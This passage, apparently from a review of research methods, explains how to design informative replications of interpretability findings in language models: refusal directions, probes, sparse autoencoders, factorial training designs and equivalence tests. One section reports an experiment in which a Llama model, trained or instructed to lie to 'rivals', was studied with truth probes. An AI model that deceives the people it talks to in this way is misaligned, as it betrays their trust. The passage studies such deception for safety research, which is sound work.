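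These studies therefore report strength relative to the length of the activations, but other units are also reasonable. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the difference between the averages for two classes was only 33 to 59 long. A strength of 1 would be about seven times larger in the first unit than in the second. *FearCaut-Qwen* used the smaller unit because the larger one would have pushed the model far outside its normal range and produced degenerate text.

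Steering at the wrong strength usually causes false disagreement, because the model's behavior doesn't change or the model breaks down. It can also cause false agreement. If the steering is strong enough, many different directions will make a model refuse almost everything, as the study of eleven refusal categories showed.

### Measurements that vary within one model

Researchers may attribute a difference in results to the models when repeating the same method on one model produces differences just as large. Repeating a method on a new model means training a new probe, and two probe training runs can produce different probes even if the models' representations match.

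Jayabahu measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, using 14 versions of the system prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. With a new probe trained for each version on conversations with allies, the AUROCs for the truth on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single probe, trained on a separate reference prompt and used for all 14 versions, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986. Both were perfect on conversations with allies, so the usual check on held-out data would not have revealed the difference.

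If the 14 versions had been 14 models, the first set of results would have looked like a striking failure to replicate. But a fixed probe isn't always better than new ones. When the model had to work out the secret value instead of reading it in the prompt, one fixed probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

The choice of prompts can also produce differences that look like differences between models. Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by their influence on refusal in Qwen3.5-4B. They added each word to a set of prompts and measured how far it moved the activation along a refusal-related direction. Rankings from seven other models had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with this one. But when the team repeated the measurement in Qwen3.5-4B with prompts that it normally answers, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the original, so changing the prompts affected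 the ranking at least as much as changing the model.

Random variation is a less likely explanation for the differences between models. The other models' rankings used only 8 prompts instead of 48, but in Qwen3.5-4B, rankings from two separate sets of 24 prompts had a correlation of 0.95. If the other models were equally consistent, rankings from two sets of 8 prompts would have a correlation of about 0.86, by a standard formula for test reliability.

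### Sparse autoencoders trained on the wrong text

An SAE can also miss a concept that is rare in its training text, even when the language model represents the concept clearly.

In an informal experiment, researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small chat model Qwen1.5-0.5B. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. A single feature from the conversation SAE approximated the model's refusal direction better than a combination of 32 features from the web SAE. The two SAEs were much closer on a general measure, explaining 81% and 75% of the variance in the activations on conversations.

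The SAE's training text mattered more than which model it was trained on. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on web text. The researchers suggest that the web-text SAE gained little from learning a feature for harmful instructions because they are rare in web text. They trained only one SAE of each kind, on one small model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. But if two developers release SAEs trained on different text, a refusal feature could appear in only one of them even if the language models were identical.

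### Symptoms and checks

| Confound | Symptom | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lineage | Agreement is strong within families and weaker between them | Count independent lineages, and compare related with unrelated pairs |
| Accident in the contrast set | A classifier that uses only the words does almost as well | Test harmless prompts with the same wording, and compare scores among prompts with the same final token |
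| Template tokens in a map | A transferred direction matches the target's own almost perfectly | Fit the map again without the template tokens |
| Labels that coincide | AUROC is near 1 on familiar cases and near 0 on new ones | Test cases in which the two labels differ |
| Shared judge | Models agree more under the judge's labels than under human ones | Label a sample of both models' replies by hand |
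| Missing behaviour | The direction is weak and the model rarely shows the behaviour | Measure the behaviour first, separately for each type of case |
| Mismatched layers or tokens | The method fails at one position and works at another | Search all layers, and match tokens by their role in the template |
| Different steering units | Steering does nothing or produces incoherent text | Try a range of strengths relative to activation length |
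| Variation within one model | New prompts change the result as much as a new model does | Repeat the measurement in the original model with different prompts |
| SAE trained on unsuitable text | No feature matches, but a difference of means works | Train both SAEs on the same text, including relevant conversations |

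## Designs that make a replication informative

Researchers can rule out many of these confounds by choosing which models to train and compare. Suppose a team wants to know whether the refusal direction depends on the pretraining data. The team can't find out by comparing released models, because they differ in too many other ways. Comparing two models that differ only in their corpus isn't enough either, because separate training runs on the same corpus also produce different models.

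### A factorial study of pretraining data

A factorial design includes every combination of the factors' options. With three data recipes, two tokenizers and two kinds of post-training, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or cells.

1. Pretrain three base models with different seeds for each pairing of recipe and tokenizer, which takes 18 runs. Keep the architecture and the amount of text the same throughout.
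2. Give copies of every base model each kind of post-training, using two post-training seeds, for a total of 72 models.
3. Extract a refusal direction from each model with the same contrast set and the same rule for choosing the layer and token.
4. Score the same harmful prompts in every model along its own direction, and correlate the scores between models.
5. Compare the average correlations for the kinds of pair in the table.

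| What differs between the two models | What lowers their correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed | Chance in post-training |
| Pretraining run | Chance in both stages |
| Pretraining run and recipe | Chance and the data |
| Pretraining run and tokenizer | Chance and the tokenizer |
| Kind of post-training, with the same base model | Post-training and its chance variation |

The effect of the data is the difference between the second and third rows:

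D = r(same recipe, different runs) − r(different recipes)

A small gap between these correlations, such as 0.80 and 0.78, would mean that the training data hardly matter, while a large one, such as 0.80 and 0.55, would mean that they matter a lot. The team can use the same models to test whether ablation works in every cell of the design.

Varying one factor at a time needs fewer models, but the effect of one factor can depend on another. Chang and colleagues compared three related recipes with two sets of safety data. Changing the recipe lowered the correlation between models' responses to jailbreaks by 0.009 with the original safety data and by 0.034 with the replacement. Both effects are small, but a study that used only the original data would have underestimated the recipe's effect.

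The team should also spread the experimental conditions evenly across its hardware. Chang and colleagues trained their hybrid runs on different machines from the released runs, so every pair of runs that shared only initial weights or only data order also differed in hardware. That difference could have hidden a small effect.

### Why each cell needs several runs

The team can't calculate D with only one run per recipe, because D requires pairs of runs from the same recipe. With three runs per recipe, it can also test D by shuffling the recipe labels among the runs. There are 280 ways to split nine runs with the same tokenizer into three groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/280, or about 0.004.

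Single runs are also unreliable for simpler comparisons. Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes by how often the resulting models failed to refuse jailbreaks. When they used one model per recipe, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the ranking given by all six models of each recipe. Even when the recipes' averages were at least 2 percentage points apart, 14.8% of the comparisons reversed the ranking.

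The standard error shows why. If a recipe has n_B base models and each gets n_P post-training seeds, the standard error of the recipe's average is

SE = √(σ_B² / n_B + σ_P² / (n_B n_P))

where σ_B is the standard deviation between base models (2.7 points) and σ_P is the standard deviation between post-training seeds (2.1 points). With one model, the error is 3.44 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between the recipes themselves. Three base models with one post-training seed each reduce it to 1.99 points.

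Adding post-training seeds takes less compute than adding base models but reduces the error less. The error is 2.93 points with four post-trained copies of one base model and 2.43 points with two base models and one copy of each. Reducing it to 1 point would take 12 base models with one copy each, and with fewer than eight base models, no number of copies would be enough.

Three base models per recipe are therefore a minimum. If the variation is normally distributed, about 25% of rankings should be reversed with one model per recipe, which is close to the observed figure, and about 16% should still be reversed with three. The number needed also depends on the outcome being measured. Base models varied more on harmless prompts, so reducing the error to 2 points there would take six per recipe. A study of directions would need a pilot to estimate the variation in its own outcome.

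Results from a single seed can be misleading. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a fine-tuned model trained with one seed seemed to improve steadily with more training data, as its error fell from 0.049 to 0.035. With three new seeds, the average error was between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at every data size. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses three seeds for each of 12 combinations of data source, scale and text selection method, for 36 runs in total. The best selection method was the same in every cell of this grid and for every seed, but the study treats three seeds as descriptive evidence rather than a formal test.

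Using the same seeds in every cell could reduce the noise. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) used the same eight seeds in all four of its training conditions and checked that its training was deterministic. If training is not deterministic, the benefit may be small, since rerunning a seed in the DataDecide models produced a model almost as different from the original as one trained with a new seed.

Confidence intervals also need to reflect variation between runs. In the hybrid runs, sharing initial weights changed the correlation by −0.001, and the 95% interval over prompts stayed within 0.01 of zero. But when Chang and colleagues left out one base model at a time, the standard error was 0.051. Adding prompts would narrow the first interval but would not help predict how another run would behave.

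### Counting models that are not independent

The formula for the effective number of independent models extends to several lineages. If n models form equal lineages of m models, with a correlation of ρ within each lineage and none between lineages, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results within a lineage have a correlation of 0.8, twelve models in three lineages of four count as 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 3.5 independent models. Adding one model to each lineage raises this only to about 3.6. Adding one model from each of three new lineages would raise it to about 6.5, if the analysis weights each lineage suitably.

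When each model simply passes or fails, researchers can calculate the highest failure rate compatible with the results. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent models all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a refusal direction works in 13 of 13 independent models, it could still fail in up to 21% of models (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). If the 13 models come from five families and each family counts only once, the limit is 45%. The limit for the original refusal study falls between these two figures, because models in one family are neither independent nor identical. A limit below 10% would require 29 independent successes and no failures.

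*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) applies a similar calculation to training runs. It divides the runs into pairs so that no run appears twice, counts the pairs that differ by no more than a preset tolerance, and calculates a one-sided 95% limit from the count.

These limits also depend on the models being a random sample of the population the claim is about. If a team tests only popular open models, the calculation provides little evidence about unreleased ones.

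### Controls

Researchers should first check that all the models show the behaviour to a similar degree. Jayabahu compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with rewards to lie with one instructed to lie. A truth probe's AUROC was 0.000 in the first and at least 0.985 in the second, but the instructed model also lied less reliably. In matched pairs from other model families, where both models always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals, the AUROC was 0.000 in both. The original difference may therefore have come from how reliably the models lied rather than from whether they were trained or instructed to lie.

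Chang and colleagues required the random-direction control to have less than a quarter of the refusal direction's effect. But a single random direction may be unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a control that ablated randomly chosen attention heads in Pythia 1B. One random choice raised the measured rate from 4% to 36%, but the rate averaged 8% over eight others. The paper recommends at least five random choices when a control has a large effect.

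If the study includes transfer, the team also needs maps fitted on neutral texts and, as a control, on mismatched pairs of texts.

A second contrast set helps separate the concept from incidental wording. Different people should write it from different sources, without seeing the first set. The team can then compare the directions from the two sets within each model. If the two directions give very different scores to the same prompts, a similar disagreement between models could come from the contrast set.

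Planting a concept in a model tests whether a method can find it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used this approach to check a measure of whether two models solve a task in the same way. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, built a small transformer for each, and generated 100 variants of each transformer. Variants of the same algorithm scored high on the measure. Different algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with those based on counting.

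For the refusal study, the team could train every model to give a fixed reply whenever a request contains an invented word, then extract a direction for that rule. If the method misses the planted direction in some models, its failure to find a refusal direction there is weak evidence that those models lack one. The team could also plant different rules in two groups of models to check that its comparison detects a real difference. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the training method affects how easy a behaviour is to find, so the team should plant the rule at the same stage of training as refusal.

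An untrained model is a useful control for probes, as it is for SAEs. If a harmfulness probe works equally well in an untrained model, it probably detects a property of the text rather than something the model has learned.

### Decisions to make before seeing the data

A team can make almost any finding appear to replicate by searching many layers and reporting the best one. It should therefore record in advance how it will choose the layer, what the main outcome is and what threshold counts as success.

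Chang and colleagues had predicted that ablation at one fixed layer and token would at least double the non-refusal rate in all twelve models, so they had to report the two exceptions. If they had not fixed the layer and token beforehand, they could have reported only the result from the best position in each model.

They also set thresholds for the correlation between refusal scores and behaviour. A correlation of at least 0.5 would mean that the refusal direction mediates differences in behaviour, 0.3 to 0.5 would mean that it partly does, and a lower value would mean that the differences arise elsewhere. At the layer they had chosen using the main recipe, the correlation was at least 0.5 for 21 of the 24 other recipes and between 0.3 and 0.5 for the remaining three.

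Researchers can search for a good layer without invalidating the test if they explore one set of models and test the result on another. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) goes further by reserving three seeds before training. Nobody has evaluated or plotted the resulting runs, so they can still be used to test later predictions.

The number of outcomes matters too. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) reports 94 numerical results. If none of the effects were real, about five would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, each result would have to be about 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.

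Advance plans can turn out to be wrong. Chang and colleagues had planned to stop and investigate if a small test run differed from the released run by more than 1% in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The largest difference was 4.7%, but a second run of their own differed from the first by a similar amount, which suggests that the limit was too strict. They trained the larger models anyway and disclosed the change. Readers can judge such decisions only if the report also includes failed predictions, as *Natural Ungrokking* does, which lists 12 failures and 22 successes.

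### Non-replication and too little data

A study may find no significant effect because it had too little data. Jayabahu calls the result for the matched pairs "a failure to reproduce, not demonstrated equivalence".

To claim that the data make no practical difference, the team needs an equivalence margin, the largest effect it would still consider negligible. Suppose it chooses 0.05 for D, the drop in correlation caused by changing the recipe. It can then interpret the 90% confidence interval as follows. (An equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval because it tests each side of the margin separately.)

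| 90% interval for D | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.03 | Any effect of the data is negligible |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | The data have an effect, but it is negligible |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | The direction depends on the data |
| −0.04 to 0.15 | There is too little data to decide |

For jailbreak behaviour, Chang and colleagues found a drop of 0.032, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.043. The drop is clearly above zero, but it would count as negligible with a margin of 0.05 and as dependence on the data with a margin of 0.02. A replication team therefore has to choose and justify the margin before seeing the results, for instance as a fraction of the difference between runs.

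A test that only requires the interval for a difference to include zero favours imprecise studies. Chang and colleagues predicted that changing hardware would alter a correlation by no more than 0.02 and that the interval would include zero. The difference was 0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.023, so the prediction succeeded. It would have narrowly failed a standard equivalence test, because the 90% interval extends to about 0.021, just above the 0.02 limit. Sun and Toneva avoid this problem by assuming at the outset that two models work differently, so weak data can't count as agreement.

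The team can define non-replication in a similar way. For example, ablation might count as replicating if its effect is at least half as large as in the original model, and as failing to replicate if the whole confidence interval lies below a fifth of the original effect. The team should accept a failure only if the new model shows the behaviour and the method finds the planted concept in that model, and should treat any result that is neither a replication nor an accepted failure as inconclusive.

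A report of no effect should also state how large an effect the study could have detected, as *The Free-Recipe Limit* does. A common standard is 2.8 standard errors, the size of effect that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. With three base models per recipe, the standard error of the difference between two recipes' non-refusal rates is √2 × 1.99, or 2.8 points, so the smallest detectable difference is about 8 points. With one model per recipe, it is almost 14 points. Most pairs of recipes in DataDecide probably differ by less than 8 points, so a comparison of two recipes would usually miss a real difference even with three models per recipe.

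### A cheaper study with released models

Researchers who can't train models can still test how widely a finding holds. They should choose models from many lineages, for example by testing one model from each of ten lineages rather than ten models from two. They also need to define the population of models they are studying, such as open chat models with at least seven billion parameters, and explain how they chose models from it.

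Next, researchers should hold out whole lineages. A team with eight lineages could use three to choose the prompts, layer rule and threshold, then test those choices once on the other five. Holding out individual models would be less informative, because another model from the same lineage might have influenced the choices.

The analysis should allow for differences between families. A simple statistical model is

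y_ij = μ + f_j + e_ij

where y_ij is the result for model i in family j, μ is the overall average, f_j is the family's deviation from it, and e_ij is the individual model's deviation from its family. The correlation within a family is then

ρ = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_e²)

If family effects have a standard deviation of 2 and individual effects a standard deviation of 1, ρ is 4/5, the 0.8 in the example of twelve models. Trott used a similar statistical model to allow for differences between random seeds. With only a few families, the estimate of σ_f will be rough, so researchers should also show each family's result separately.

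This study can't isolate the effect of the corpus, but researchers can do so with the post-trained DataDecide models. Chang and colleagues used about 1.9 GPU-hours per model to generate and judge the replies.

### Cost and the small-model objection

The full factorial study would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible with models of a billion parameters. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours on H200s for each pretraining run and about 32 to post-train and evaluate each model. At those rates, 18 runs and 72 models would take about 15,700 GPU-hours, 85% of them for pretraining. Their own project took 11,397 GPU-hours. At seven billion parameters, one run can take about 15,000 GPU-hours on older A100s, so the 18 pretraining runs alone would take about 270,000.

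Cost limits such studies to small models, which may not be representative of frontier models. Biderman and colleagues warn that, without a predictive theory, success at one scale is only a limited guide to the next. Larger models might represent refusal more consistently across training runs, or have more redundant pathways for it.

Trott defends starting with a narrow test, arguing that if researchers hope to generalise at all, they should be able to do so between seeds of the same small model. This supports using small models to test methods and find confounds, but a failure in small models would not show that larger ones fail too.

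Researchers can also repeat a study at several model sizes and look for a trend, but the trend may depend on the measure. Chang and colleagues measured the gap in agreement between copies of one run and separate runs, at 150 million and a billion parameters. The gap was slightly smaller at the larger size when they counted non-refusals, but it rose from 0.064 to 0.165 when they counted only harmful replies.

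A more direct approach is to test whether a small model works like a particular larger one. Sun and Toneva did this for a task in which models work out which of two people received an object. Their measure averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. They conclude that, for this task, studying Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B. However, two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and the largest model was far smaller than current assistants. Nobody has shown that a small model can substitute for a larger one in this way when studying refusal or deception.

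Intermediate checkpoints of a large model may be a better guide than a small model. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that such checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model will memorise. A frontier developer could save a checkpoint late in pretraining, continue training from it on several mixtures of text, and post-train each branch with several seeds. This would cost much less than repeating pretraining, but it would test only the effect of the final part of the pretraining data.

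Developers could also search for the direction afresh in every new model. Trott considers the related objection that automated tools might make generalisation unnecessary, and replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike and why. A fresh search can also miss a direction or find an artefact, so developers need controlled studies to learn how often that happens. For a safeguard on a frontier model, developers can best use small models to test the method and estimate its error rates, before testing directly on the frontier model.
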